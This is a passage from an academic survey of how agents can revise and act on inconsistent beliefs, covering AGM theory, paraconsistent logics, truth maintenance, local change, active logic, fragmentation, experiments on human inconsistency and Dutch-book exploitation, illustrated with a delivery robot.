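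Schwind and colleagues stay closer to the original postulates. They want an agent to be able to correct one belief without settling every other conflict. Suppose the robot has conflicting reports about the door, and believes that the ramp is clear and the battery full. It then learns that the ramp is blocked. Under the AGM Consistency postulate, it would also have to resolve the unrelated conflict about the door. If it just added the message, it would have a second conflict, about the ramp. The sensible result is to change only the belief about the ramp, and keep both the conflict about the door and the belief about the battery.

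To get this result, Schwind and colleagues redefine what it means to add a message. In LP, a sentence that is at least true in some state stays at least true if we change any basic claim in that state to "both", so most of the states that fit an agent's beliefs are uninformative variants of others. Discarding these variants leaves the representative states. For "the door is unlocked and the ramp is clear", the only representative state is the one in which each part is plainly true. The agent adds a message by keeping the representative states of its old beliefs in which the message is at least true. If there are none, it has to revise by choosing the most plausible states in which the message is at least true.

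The robot's beliefs about the route have three representative states:

- The door is unlocked, the ramp is clear and the route is usable.
- The ramp is clear and the route is not usable, but the door is both locked and unlocked.
- The door is unlocked and the route is not usable, but the ramp is both clear and blocked.

When the robot learns that the route is not usable, it rules out the first state and keeps the other two, so it doesn't have to revise. It still believes that the door is unlocked and the ramp is clear, but also that the door is locked or the ramp is blocked. The robot learns a little more this way than it would from simple addition in LP, which would also allow the route to be both usable and not usable. But it has corrected neither belief, and ranking its beliefs differently would not change the result.

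The outcome depends on how the robot stores its beliefs. Its three sentences are classically equivalent to the plain list "the door is unlocked, the ramp is clear, the route is usable", which has only one representative state. Had the robot stored this list, the message would have ruled that state out and forced a revision. Schwind and colleagues note that such differences are expected, because classically equivalent sentences need not be equivalent in LP. They also prove that for every AGM revision operator there is an LP operator that gives the same results, provided the agent's beliefs are consistent and the agent first rewrites them as a list of the classical states they allow.

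Their distance-based operators choose the states closest to the old beliefs. Changing a claim from true to false, or back, adds 1 to the distance, and changing it from true or false to "both" adds a fixed amount C. For a robot that stored the plain list, marking the route as both usable and not usable would add C, and marking it as only not usable would add 1. The robot therefore keeps the conflict if C is less than 1. Otherwise, it gives up the belief that the route is usable, and with it the rule that implied this.

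Schwind and colleagues illustrate the effect of C with an agent that has settled opinions on 12 claims and receives a message that it can accommodate in four main ways:

| Claims reversed | Claims marked "both" | Cost | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5C | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 4C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 + 2C | 4 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

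The agent believes whatever holds in all the lowest-penalty states. When C is 1, three of the options tie, and when C is 2, the last two tie. When C is 13, the agent reverses seven opinions to avoid any conflict. When C is 0.5, it reverses none and treats five conflicts as the best outcome, including versions of the second and third options in which the reversed claims also become conflicts. An agent with C below 1 never gives up an old belief. If C is at least 1 and the agent's beliefs and the message are both free of conflict on some claims, the result is also free of conflict on those claims.

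### Trivialisers and consistency operators

*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Carrara, Fazio and Pra Baldi, 2022) offers another repair, which replaces the test for conflict. An agent that learns p needs to give something up only if it has a trivialiser of p, a belief that together with p implies everything. Believing ¬p is not enough by itself. The agent removes enough beliefs to get rid of the trivialisers and then adds p. This operation satisfies generalised versions of all eight AGM postulates. In classical logic, an agent has a trivialiser of p exactly when it believes ¬p, so the generalised postulates coincide with the usual ones.

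However, ordinary sentences in LP have no trivialisers, because no set of them implies everything. Carrara and colleagues acknowledge that their operation therefore only adds sentences, without removing any, when an agent applies it directly to sentences. It works better on algebras of propositions in which some combinations are absolutely impossible. A designer could use such an algebra to specify that the robot cannot be in two rooms at once, while still allowing conflicting reports about doors. But the designer must then decide which contradictions are intolerable.

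Logics of formal inconsistency let the agent make that decision in its own language. They add an operator ∘, where ∘p means that p behaves consistently. Testa (2015) explains in *The Cost of Consistency* that p and ¬p do not entail everything in these logics, but p, ¬p and ∘p together do. An agent can therefore reason classically about the subjects it takes to be consistent. If a robot believes ∘p for every claim about its battery but not for claims about doors, contradictory battery readings will entail everything, as in classical logic, while contradictory reports about doors will not.

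Testa and colleagues used paraconsistent logics to extend external revision, in which the agent adds p before it gives up ¬p, from belief bases to belief sets. This is possible because the temporary contradiction no longer implies every sentence. The same change of logic also makes consolidation and semi-revision of belief sets possible. Testa argues that the temporary contradiction can be useful as a sign that something in the agent's beliefs needs attention, and that always avoiding contradictions conflicts with the aim of losing as little information as possible.

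Entrenchment was harder to carry over. An entrenchment ordering has to treat equivalent sentences alike, even when they occur inside longer ones, but in many of these logics two sentences can be equivalent while their negations are not. For example, "p" may be equivalent to "p and p" although "not p" is not equivalent to "not (p and p)". In another paper titled *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024, revised 2025) strengthen one of these logics so that equivalent sentences can replace each other inside longer ones. They then define entrenchment for the strengthened logic and use the entrenchment ordering to construct revision. The agent can say which beliefs behave consistently and rank its beliefs by how readily it would give them up, although it still has to get the ranking from elsewhere.

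### The cost of paraconsistent inference

Blocking explosion does not make reasoning easy. Deciding whether q follows from A in LP is coNP-complete, just as in classical logic. It is in coNP because a single assignment can prove that q does not follow. It is coNP-hard because LP has the same logical truths as classical logic. If a formula is false when some of its claims have the value "both", it stays false when we change those values to true or false. So a fast method for LP would also let us decide which formulas are true under every classical assignment.

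Four-valued logic is just as hard, although it has no logical truths, because any formula has the value "neither" when all the claims in it do. We can decide whether a formula is a classical truth by checking whether it follows in four-valued logic from "x or not x" for each claim x in it. These premises exclude the value "neither" and leave the three values of LP.

An agent that uses these logics can still save work, because it doesn't have to find every way of repairing its beliefs, the task that makes full meet base revision Π₂-complete. In 1984 Hector Levesque identified a case in which the saving is much larger. His logic keeps the classical account of implicit belief, but evaluates explicit beliefs in situations that may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. Determining whether the agent explicitly believes something is then tractable if both its beliefs and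 the question are in conjunctive normal form (conjunctions of clauses).

This is because the agent never has to chain clauses together. It explicitly believes a clause if and only if that clause contains every part of some stored clause. If no stored clause fits inside the one in question, some situation supports everything except the parts of that clause. This situation supports at least one part of every stored clause but no part of the clause in question. An agent with 1,000 stored clauses can therefore answer a question with ten clauses in at most 10,000 comparisons.

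The robot's stored clauses are u, r and "¬u or ¬r or s". It explicitly believes "the door is unlocked or it is Tuesday", because that contains u. It does not explicitly believe s, that the route is usable, because no stored clause is contained in s. The robot answers quickly because it doesn't draw this conclusion, even though it needs it.

Putting sentences into this form can also make them much longer. If the robot believes that both doors are open in at least one of 30 pairs, the direct translation has over a billion clauses. Engineers usually avoid this by introducing new claims as abbreviations, but an agent has to chain clauses together to unpack them. Levesque himself later criticised the approach in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2004), which argues that its treatment of disjunctions is sometimes too demanding and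 sometimes too weak. For example, an agent that knows a parcel is in bay A or bay B, and finds that it is not in A, ought to look in B, but the approach does not support that inference.

### Recovering lost inferences

Defenders of paraconsistent logic have several ways to restore such inferences. Priest proposed that an agent should assume no more conflict than it has to. In *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020), the agent does this by discarding a state if another state also fits its beliefs and has conflicts on only some of the same claims. If the beliefs are consistent, only classical states remain, and the robot can again infer that the route is usable. After the message, it must assume a conflict about the door, the ramp or the route. It withdraws its conclusion about the route but continues to reason normally about everything else.

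This recovers what most agents would want, but it takes more computation. A proof that a conclusion does not follow must now include a state with no unnecessary conflicts, and checking that the state has none may take a solver call. Deciding whether a conclusion follows is Π₂-complete, which puts it in the same class as full meet base revision.

Alternatively, the designer can add a better conditional. Girard and Tanaka report that no connective definable in LP behaves like a proper "if … then", so they add one. Their "if p then q" has the value of q when p is at least true, and is true when p is false. This lets the robot infer from its rule and its other two beliefs that the route is usable, without allowing explosion. But the robot cannot reason backwards from ¬q to ¬p. If p is true and q is both true and false, "if p then q" and ¬q are at least true while ¬p is false. So the robot could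 not use the message that the route is not usable to conclude that the door is locked or the ramp blocked, and it would need that inference to work out what went wrong.

A consistency operator restores both kinds of reasoning for claims that the agent believes behave consistently. But the logics that Testa and colleagues use contain classical logic, so deciding what follows in them is at least as hard as in classical logic. The agent also needs some basis for its beliefs about which claims behave consistently, because if it assumes that they all do, any contradiction will again imply every claim.

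### Rejecting a claim

In classical logic, a robot can reject "the door is unlocked" by asserting that it isn't. In the paraconsistent logic LP, that assertion leaves open that the door is also unlocked. Leaving the claim out of the robot's beliefs isn't enough to reject it either, because a robot with no opinion about the door would also leave it out. A robot using LP therefore seems unable to tell a colleague that the door is locked and *not* unlocked, in the sense most people would intend.

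One answer, from Edwin Mares, is to store rejected sentences in a separate list. As Testa and colleagues describe his model, an agent's inconsistent beliefs are still coherent if it does not accept and reject the same sentence. For Carrara and colleagues, an agent that believes p can instead revise by ¬p and then contract by p, after which it accepts ¬p and no longer accepts p. If the language has a consistency operator ∘, the agent can reject p in the language itself by believing both ¬p and ∘p.

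Each of these makes rejection possible by bringing back something the agent has to keep free of conflict. If the robot has rejected p and then receives evidence for p, it must either refuse the evidence or withdraw the rejection. It must also notice when its other beliefs imply a sentence it has rejected. That may take as much computation as finding a contradiction did before, but the robot needs to do it only for claims it has explicitly rejected.

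### Acting on contradictory beliefs

A robot may also believe both that an act will achieve its purpose and that it won't. Suppose it has to take medicine to a ward and has conflicting reports on whether the ramp leads there. One planner might take the ramp because the robot believes it will work, while another might avoid it because the robot also believes it will fail. Both follow the robot's beliefs, and LP gives no reason to prefer either.

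A defender can reply that classical logic does not choose acts either, and that choosing them is a job for decision theory. But a planner designed for consistent beliefs has no rule for a route that it believes will both work and fail, so the designer has to add one. The robot might look at the ramp before deciding, or take another route that has only favourable reports. If it can do neither, it must judge which report is more reliable. For that it needs credences or an ordering like entrenchment, which an AGM agent also needs to revise its beliefs. By waiting, the robot may get better evidence before it has to choose between the reports, or may find that it doesn't need the ramp and so doesn't have to choose.

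## Agents that check only part of their beliefs

An agent can keep classical logic and still avoid explosion if it never combines its contradictory beliefs in an inference. The robot that stores ¬s alongside u, r and its rule, but has not yet derived s, is an example. Several designs rely on this by limiting which inferences an agent draws or which beliefs it checks when a message arrives.

### Recorded reasons

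In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records why an agent holds each of its beliefs. As Almeida and Casals explain, the system marks a belief IN if the agent currently accepts it and OUT if not, and links it to the beliefs that support it. The robot's system would record yesterday's check as the reason for u, the camera image as the reason for r, and u and r together, through the rule, as the reason for s.

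When the message arrives, the system finds both s and ¬s marked IN. It follows the links back from s to the assumptions behind it and marks one of them, say u, OUT. s then has no support, so it goes OUT too, along with anything that depended on it, such as the belief that the parcel will arrive by noon. This method is called dependency-directed backtracking. Simpler programs undid their most recent assumptions first, so a robot that had just assumed something about its battery would have withdrawn that assumption before the one about the door.

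Recording the reasons for beliefs makes a contradiction easier to repair but doesn't help the agent find it. If the robot has not yet derived s, the system detects no conflict.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version keeps several sets of assumptions side by side and records which combinations have led to contradictions. The robot could use it to plan one route assuming the door is locked and another assuming the ramp is blocked, and switch between them without starting again. The robot would then have noticed and contained the contradiction, and could put off deciding which assumption to drop.

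### Checking only what is relevant

In *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, Wassermann (2000) set out to replace AGM theory's ideal reasoner with an agent that has finite memory and needs time to calculate. She wanted a theory that distinguishes explicit from implicit beliefs, stops a contradiction from implying everything, changes beliefs as little as possible, and is computationally feasible.

Wassermann's main tool is local change. An agent may hold very many beliefs, but it uses only a few at a time. Wassermann and Hansson (1999), in *Local Change*, therefore define a consequence operator that considers only the relevant part of a belief base, and use it to define local versions of the belief change operations. A contradiction elsewhere in the base then does not affect the result.

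To apply this, an agent needs a way to find the relevant part of its beliefs. *Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann 2000) gives one for faulty circuits. Its example circuit has 11 components and is described by 33 sentences. For each component, two rules describe its behaviour and a third sentence says that it works. Someone then observes that signals C and F are both off. Component Y inverts C, so Y's output should be on, and component Z should turn F on whenever Y's output is on. The observation therefore contradicts the assumption that every component works.

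The program starts from the claims in the observation, C and F, and follows the circuit's connections outwards, one step at a time. It reaches Y, Z and a third component that takes F as an input. Only nine of the 33 sentences mention these components, and the program revises only those nine. It finds the kernels, the smallest inconsistent sets of sentences, and removes at least one sentence from each. The remaining sentences imply that either Y or Z is broken. The third component turns out to be irrelevant, but the program still avoids checking the other 24 sentences.

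The search for relevant components reaches the most closely connected ones first and can stop at any time. If the agent runs out of time or memory, it works with the components it has reached so far.

The agent can miss contradictions this way. In Wassermann's circuit another component, W3, turns C on when two signals, G4 and G5, are both on. If the agent had already recorded that both signals are on, learning that C is off would give it reason to doubt W3 too. But the search only follows connections forwards from C and never reaches W3, so the agent would go on believing that W3 works, that both its inputs are on and that its output is off. Almeida and Casals mention the general problem that local updates can produce hidden global conflicts. A search in both directions would catch this contradiction, but it would also retrieve more of the circuit, and in a densely connected base might retrieve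 nearly everything.

### Contraction in linear time

An agent can check all of its beliefs, rather than only some, by using a weaker logic. *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, by Alechina, Jago and Logan, describes an agent whose memory holds only basic claims and their negations. Its program consists of rules of the form "if A₁, …, Aₙ, then B", where each part is a basic claim or the negation of one. The agent applies a rule when all the rule's conditions are in memory, and records the reason for each conclusion, much as Doyle's system does. It counts its beliefs as inconsistent only if some claim and its negation are both in memory.

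To give up a belief A, the agent does the following:

1. It deletes the record of every inference that used A as a premise.
2. It goes through the recorded reasons for A. If A was an observation, it deletes that record. If it inferred A from other beliefs, it gives up the weakest of those beliefs by the same procedure.
3. It deletes A.

With n beliefs in memory and r rules with at most k conditions each, this takes time proportional to kr + n. An agent with 5,000 beliefs and 1,000 rules with three conditions each needs about 9,000 elementary steps.

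The agent ranks its beliefs to find the weakest premise. A reason is as strong as its weakest premise, and a belief is as strong as the strongest reason for it. If the camera's view of the ramp has strength 8 and yesterday's check of the door has strength 5, then s, which depends on both, has strength 5. Computing all the rankings adds time proportional to n log n + kr.

The agent revises its beliefs by adding the message, firing all its rules, and giving up the weaker side of every contradiction it finds. If the staff's message ¬s has strength 7, the robot gives up s and, with it, u. If the message has strength 3, the robot gives up the message instead, which violates the Success postulate. Alechina and colleagues prove that revision meets the other five basic AGM postulates, adapted to this logic, and that contraction meets all the basic ones except recovery.

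These results depend on how little the logic can prove. The robot now believes that the ramp is clear and that the route is not usable, and no longer believes that the door is unlocked. But unlike the robot that used entrenchment and classical logic, it can't infer that the door is locked, because its rule only lets it reason from the door and the ramp to the route. The designer could add rules for this and other inferences, but each would make the program longer.

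The logic also lacks the law of excluded middle. A robot with the rules "if the lift works, corridor B is the best way" and "if the lift does not work, corridor B is the best way" won't conclude that corridor B is the best way until it learns whether the lift works. For the same reason, it will overlook the earlier section's contradictory reports about the lift and the gate. The robot never revises its rules, so if the rule about the route is wrong, it will keep blaming the door or the ramp.

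Meeting the contraction postulates is therefore a modest achievement. Alechina and colleagues show that an agent which has fired only some of its rules still counts as a perfect reasoner, provided the unfired rules are not among its beliefs. By that standard, an agent that had fired no rules would also count as one. In practice, it matters more whether the rules cover the inferences the agent needs.

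Samir Chopra, Rohit Parikh and Wassermann proposed a method in 2001 in which the agent selects a set of relevant basic claims and reasons closely about those, but only roughly about the rest. According to Alechina and colleagues, giving up a sentence A takes time proportional to |K| · |A| · 2^S, where |K| is the length of the agent's belief base, |A| is the length of the sentence and S is the number of selected claims. Selecting 10 claims multiplies the time by about a thousand, and selecting 20 multiplies it by about a million. The result comes closer to classical contraction as S grows, so an agent with more time can select more claims, but it has to select them before it knows where the contradiction is.

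### Inference in time steps

Classical logic specifies what follows from a set of beliefs, but not when an agent will have worked it out. Active logic, which Donald Perlis and his colleagues have developed since about 1990, also represents when the agent reaches each conclusion. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues give it a formal semantics in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*. The agent draws its inferences in numbered steps and always has a belief about which step it has reached. By default it carries each belief forward to the next step. If it believes both p and ¬p at some step, it carries neither forward, and records that they conflicted and when.

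Suppose the robot stores its rule as "if the door is unlocked (u), then if the ramp is clear (r), the route is usable (s)". At step 0 it has the rule, u, r and ¬s, which are already inconsistent. At step 1 it infers that if the ramp is clear, the route is usable. At step 2 it infers s, so it now has both s and ¬s and can notice the contradiction for the first time. It records the conflict at step 3.

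Suspending both sides blocks explosion but doesn't remove the cause of the conflict. At step 2 the robot still has the ramp belief and the conditional it derived at step 1, and from these it infers s again at step 3. ¬s came from a message, so nothing restores it. With these rules alone, the robot would go back to believing the route is usable, and its note of the conflict would be its only record that anyone had said otherwise. It needs further rules that respond to the note by looking for the source of s. Active logic allows such rules because the agent can reason about its own past steps. Truth maintenance systems leave this job to a separate process.

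Anderson and colleagues also model how an agent's inconsistent beliefs can look consistent to it when it doesn't recognise that two of them are about the same claim. For example, the robot may have "door 12 is locked" from the floor plan and "the ward door is unlocked" from a nurse without realising that these are the same door. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, active logic lets it draw all the classical conclusions about the world, given enough steps. If they are inconsistent, it may still draw ordinary conclusions from them, but "p and ¬p, therefore q" is not a valid step.

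### Fragmentation

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar account of people in 1982. He argued that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, each consistent, which guide behaviour in different situations. Johnston describes a version of Lewis's example that Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo worked out in more detail. When Andy is on foot, he thinks that Charing Cross Road in London runs east to west. When he takes the train, a misleading turn in the line makes him think that it runs north to south. He uses the first belief to plan walks and the second to answer fellow passengers' questions. He never believes that the road runs both east to west and north to south. According to Lewis, someone who noticed such a conflict would fix it.

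Lewis wanted to explain inconsistent beliefs without giving up classical logic. If an agent reasons classically within each fragment but never combines premises from different fragments, it cannot draw any conclusions from a contradiction between them. Robert Stalnaker had another reason to accept fragmentation. He represents a state of belief by the possible worlds it leaves open. Inconsistent beliefs leave no worlds open, so a single state would represent all inconsistent agents in the same way. If Andy's beliefs are divided into two fragments, each fragment leaves some worlds open.

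Elga and Rayo define fragments by what information an agent can access for a given purpose. In one of their cases, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H when asked who she is, but he can't answer when asked who lives in apartment 2H. Because he has the information for one purpose and lacks it for the other, they describe his beliefs relative to the conditions that elicit them, rather than simply asking whether he believes that she lives there. Jack doesn't contradict himself, so their account covers failures of recall as well as contradictions.

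Fragments may share most of their contents. Andy needs the same beliefs about space, streets and trains whichever way he travels.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek objects that fragmentation allows too much inconsistency. If a fragmented agent believes p, it may still believe ¬p in another fragment, so we can infer almost nothing about what it doesn't believe from what it does. He thinks people avoid blatant contradictions and miss only less obvious ones, and he wants a principled way to distinguish the two.

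On Hoek's theory, a belief is an answer to a particular question. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. "Is the door unlocked, and is the ramp clear?" has four cells. A belief consists of a question and the set of cells that the agent leaves open. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question also settles the smaller one, so "is the door unlocked?" is part of the question about the door and the ramp. Hoek requires a minimally rational agent to believe, about every part of a question, exactly what follows from its beliefs about the whole question.

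On this account, the robot's four sentences about the route are blatantly inconsistent. If the rule answers a question about the door, the ramp and the route together, the other three sentences answer parts of that question. The robot must then apply them all to the larger question, and together the four sentences rule out every possible answer.

Now suppose the robot believes that exactly one of lifts 1 and 2 is working, exactly one of lifts 2 and 3, and exactly one of lifts 1 and 3. These beliefs can't all be true, because at least two of the three lifts must be in the same condition. But each belief answers a question about a different pair of lifts. Any two of these questions have only one lift in common, and neither belief settles whether that lift works, so the two beliefs don't conflict about it. Hoek calls such an inconsistency opaque, and a minimally rational agent may have it. His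 own example is an agent who believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob taller than Cob, and Cob taller than Hob.

The robot would discover the inconsistency if it asked which of the three lifts are working, because its beliefs rule out all eight possible answers. Joe, who thinks he is free on the evening of Sarah's party, has likewise answered three separate questions without asking the one that connects them.

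Unlike fragmentation, Hoek's theory explains why beliefs are better integrated where questions overlap. But big questions are demanding, because the number of possible answers can double with each yes-or-no question they include, and Hoek counts the inability to ask such questions among the limits on deduction. The contradictions an agent finds therefore depend on the questions it asks, and it can't always tell in advance whether a question will expose one.

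Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, offers a logic for agents with different limits on inference. The logic gives each agent a belief base and its own consequence function, which has the three basic properties of Cn but may leave out sentences that follow from the base. The agent implicitly believes only what its function yields, so a contradiction in the base need not commit it to believing everything. Gutsche also shows that the standard possible-worlds semantics for belief covers exactly the agents whose functions leave nothing out.

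In Gutsche's example, Alice and Bob sort restaurants by price. Alice believes that:

- a certain restaurant is cheap;
- no restaurant is both cheap and expensive;
- whenever she finds a restaurant cheap, Bob does too;
- whenever Bob calls a restaurant cheap, she finds it expensive.

These beliefs are inconsistent, because the restaurant would have to be both cheap and expensive by Alice's standards. But she may reason about one question at a time, as in Hoek's theory. She concludes that the restaurant is not expensive when she thinks about her own categories, and that Bob finds it cheap when she thinks about his. She doesn't notice the contradiction because she doesn't translate his verdict back into her own terms. Gutsche also suggests that Alice might only be limited in how she chains conditionals together. Her beliefs would then be less coherent, since she could still apply the two conditionals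 in turn, inferring from "cheap" that Bob finds the restaurant cheap, and from this that it is expensive.

Agents can remove such contradictions without noticing them. Gutsche cites experiments by Jérôme Euzenat (2017) in which artificial agents sorted objects by their own categories and relied on translations between their categories and other agents'. When a translation led to a failed exchange, the agents revised it. The agents always became fully consistent in a setting that made each of them eventually use all its translations. That condition matters because a robot that never visits a storeroom gets no feedback on its beliefs about it. The existing logical model of these experiments covers only agents with consistent beliefs. It is still unknown when agents with incomplete inference become consistent through repeated interaction, which Gutsche plans to study.

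### Experiments on human inconsistency

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo tried to show that individuals hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. To do so, they tried to rule out the possibility that people who gave contradictory answers had guessed, changed their minds or understood the questions differently.

In the first experiment, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants saw the questions in that order, and others saw them in reverse, so that they thought about mammals just before being asked whether whales have hair. Participants could answer "I don't know", which discouraged guessing, and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

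When the whale question came first, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to make changes than those who had been consistent. Of all participants who made changes, 70% changed an answer that had caused an inconsistency.

The second experiment tested whether people had merely reinterpreted the questions. Its 274 participants each answered one set like those in the first experiment and one ambiguous set, both in the harder order. One ambiguous set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks do, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and has no contradictory beliefs.

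| | Ordinary questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their interpretation of a question | 56% | 87% |

On the strictest count, 8% of participants gave inconsistent answers to the ordinary questions, chose to revise them, and said their original answer had been wrong. This is good evidence that some people hold inconsistent beliefs about dull subjects in which they have no stake. The 8% figure does not estimate how common such beliefs are, because the researchers chose questions likely to reveal them. But each person answered only one ordinary set, and if ten such sets each had an independent 8% chance of exposing an inconsistency, 57% of people would show at least one.

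Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their results. If fragments are divided by topic, all three questions about whales and mammals should belong to the same one. If each statement has its own fragment, the fragments explain nothing. Sommer and Lombrozo prefer a simpler account, in which large bodies of beliefs are normally inconsistent and people correct inconsistencies only among beliefs they have in mind together. Hoek's theory also fits the results, since none of the three questions is part of another. A defender of Elga and Rayo could reply that their fragments are divided by what a person can access, not by topic, and that the order of the questions did change what people could readily recall. On that reading, though, "fragment" may just mean whatever a person can recall at the moment.

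### Decisions that draw on several fragments

The philosopher Aaron Norby made this complaint in 2014. If people's beliefs come in fragments, we can't predict what they will do without knowing which fragment is active, and Norby argued that the theory does not specify this. Psychologists who divide the mind into parts usually divide it by subject matter, but Andy's two fragments are about the same road. Without an independent way to identify the active fragment, the theory amounts only to the claim that the active beliefs guide action and the others don't.

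Elga and Rayo's conditions help with Andy, since we can see whether he is walking or on a train. Johnston argues that such conditions would still not be enough, because some decisions need both fragments. Her main case is a smoker who has just resolved for the fourth time to stop and must decide whether to give away her cigarettes. If she relies only on her record, she will keep them, and there was little point in making the resolution. If she relies only on her resolution, she ignores good evidence that she may fail. She could merge the fragments by giving up one belief, but then she would lose what she learned from that way of thinking. Johnston concludes that the smoker should keep both beliefs and weigh them against each other in the same piece of reasoning, which fragmentation does not allow.

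It is less clear what she should use to weigh them. Johnston doubts that credences, the obvious choice, would help the smoker decide. They seem more useful to a robot, because whether a corridor is open doesn't depend on the robot keeping its resolve.

Suppose the robot keeps its cleaning schedule separate from its delivery map. The schedule lists the east corridor as closed from two until three, but the map lists it as open all day. The robot can use the schedule for cleaning and the map for deliveries for months without trouble. Then someone asks it to take a mop to a cleaner at the far end of the corridor at half past two. Fragmentation explains how the robot came to have both beliefs, but not which one it will act on.

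Local change does give an answer. The robot starts from the claims that the request mentions, follows their connections into both the schedule and the map, and finds the contradiction before it sets off. It can then compare the two entries by strength, as Alechina and colleagues' agent would. But this removes the boundary between the fragments at the point where the robot has to decide, so it must still revise its beliefs, though only a few of them. If it runs out of time before the search reaches both entries, it will act on whichever it found first. That may depend on whether the request began with the mop or with the corridor, so someone who knew how the robot searches could choose its route by how they worded the request.

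## Whether an agent with inconsistent beliefs can be exploited

Someone who can change a delivery robot's route by rewording a request may also be able to take its money. Suppose the building's owners give the robot a budget, and it uses its beliefs to decide what to buy and how much to pay.

### Dutch books

Let A be the claim that the lift will work tomorrow. The robot has a credence of 0.7 in A, based on the maintenance schedule, and 0.5 in not-A, based on its own log of breakdowns. A trader sells tickets that pay €1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. The robot values a ticket on A at €0.70 and a ticket on not-A at €0.50, so it buys both at those prices. It pays €1.20 and gets back €1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses €0.20 whether or not the lift works. If its credences had added up to less than 1, the trader could have profited by buying both tickets from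 the robot.

These two bets are a Dutch book, because the agent finds each one acceptable but together they lose whatever happens. Skyrms's *Coherence* describes how Bruno de Finetti used this idea in 1937 as a foundation for probability theory. De Finetti treated an agent's credence in a claim as the value the agent places on a contract that pays one unit if the claim is true. If no bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent in a finite number of bets, the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. Conversely, if the agent's credences obey those laws, no bettor can make such a book.

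An agent can therefore have inconsistent beliefs without being open to a Dutch book. The robot with 500 map entries believes each entry and also believes that one of them is wrong, but its credences are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it while it bets at those credences. If it treated its beliefs as certainties, it would pay €501 for tickets on all 501, of which at most 500 can pay out. Its four sentences about the route are more dangerous, because at most three can be true. If it paid €0.80 for a ticket on each, it would spend €3.20 and get back at most €3.

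### Money pumps

A trader can also exploit a fragmented agent, which uses different beliefs in different situations. Suppose the robot owns a blue battery, and it consults the manufacturer's catalogue when buying and its own log when selling. According to the catalogue, red batteries last longer than blue ones, but according to the log, blue ones last longer.

1. The trader offers to sell it a red battery for the blue one plus €1. The robot is buying, so it consults the catalogue and accepts.
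2. The trader then offers to buy the red battery back, giving the blue one in return, for a fee of €1. The robot is selling, so it consults the log and accepts.
3. The robot has its blue battery again and €2 less, and the trader can start over.

This is a money pump. The robot always wants the battery that lasts longer, and it loses money only because its two sources disagree about which one that is.

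Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that a language model can acquire a similar weakness from writers who are each consistent. Suppose half the writers in its training data assert a claim and half deny it, but the first half produce 70% of the formal writing and the second half produce 70% of the informal writing. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked informally. A trader could ask informally to buy a ticket from the model for €0.30 that pays €1 if the claim is true, then ask formally to sell it back for €0.70.

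Style is evidence about who is writing, which could be a partial defense of the model, but whoever asks the question chooses its style, so the style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove this weakness, because this kind of training never compares the two answers.

### Ways to avoid the loss

The trader's profits depend on several assumptions about the robot, and a designer can change them.

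The robot bets exactly at its credences. If it kept a margin of €0.10 on each ticket, it would pay €0.60 and €0.40 for the tickets on the lift, so it would get back the €1 it spent. In general, an agent with separate buying and selling prices avoids a sure loss if and only if some coherent set of credences lies between them, a result Dragonevskiy takes from Peter Walley's 1991 work. However, the margin would also make the robot turn down some bets that it should have taken.

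The robot also considers each bet by itself. If the trader offered both tickets as a package for €1.20, the robot could easily see that the package always pays €1, so a sensible trader will offer them separately, perhaps a week apart. The robot could compare each new ticket with all those it already holds, but to do this reliably it would have to solve the consistency problem it has already failed to solve.

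The robot in the battery trades neither looks ahead nor remembers. If it foresaw the second trade, it would refuse the first, but to do so it would need to know that it uses different beliefs when it sells. Giving the robot a memory is easier. If it noticed that it had the same battery as yesterday and €2 less, it could stop trading with that person.

This assumes that the robot can decline to bet. Sometimes it can't, because any route it chooses is in effect a bet on which corridors are open, and waiting at the charging station is a bet that nobody needs the delivery soon.

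### Who can find the exploit

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.9 in a description of the building with hundreds of clauses, and a trader sells it a ticket for €0.90 that pays €1 if the description is true. If the description contradicts itself, the ticket can never pay, and the trader keeps the money. But if the description is consistent, it may be true, and the trader would then lose €0.10. To know that the profit is certain, the trader has to solve the same satisfiability problem that the robot failed to solve.

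Deciding whether a finite set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, as Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives the argument. If k credences are coherent, they fit some probability function that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 states of the world. A list of those states and their probabilities is a short proof of coherence, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-hard because an agent that is certain of every sentence in a set has coherent credences if and only if the set is satisfiable.

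Simplifying the language may not make the problem easier. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), checking credences for coherence remains NP-complete in some cases where checking ordinary beliefs for consistency takes only polynomial time. So a trader with no more computing power than the agent may be unable to find the agent's incoherence, for the same reason the agent can't.

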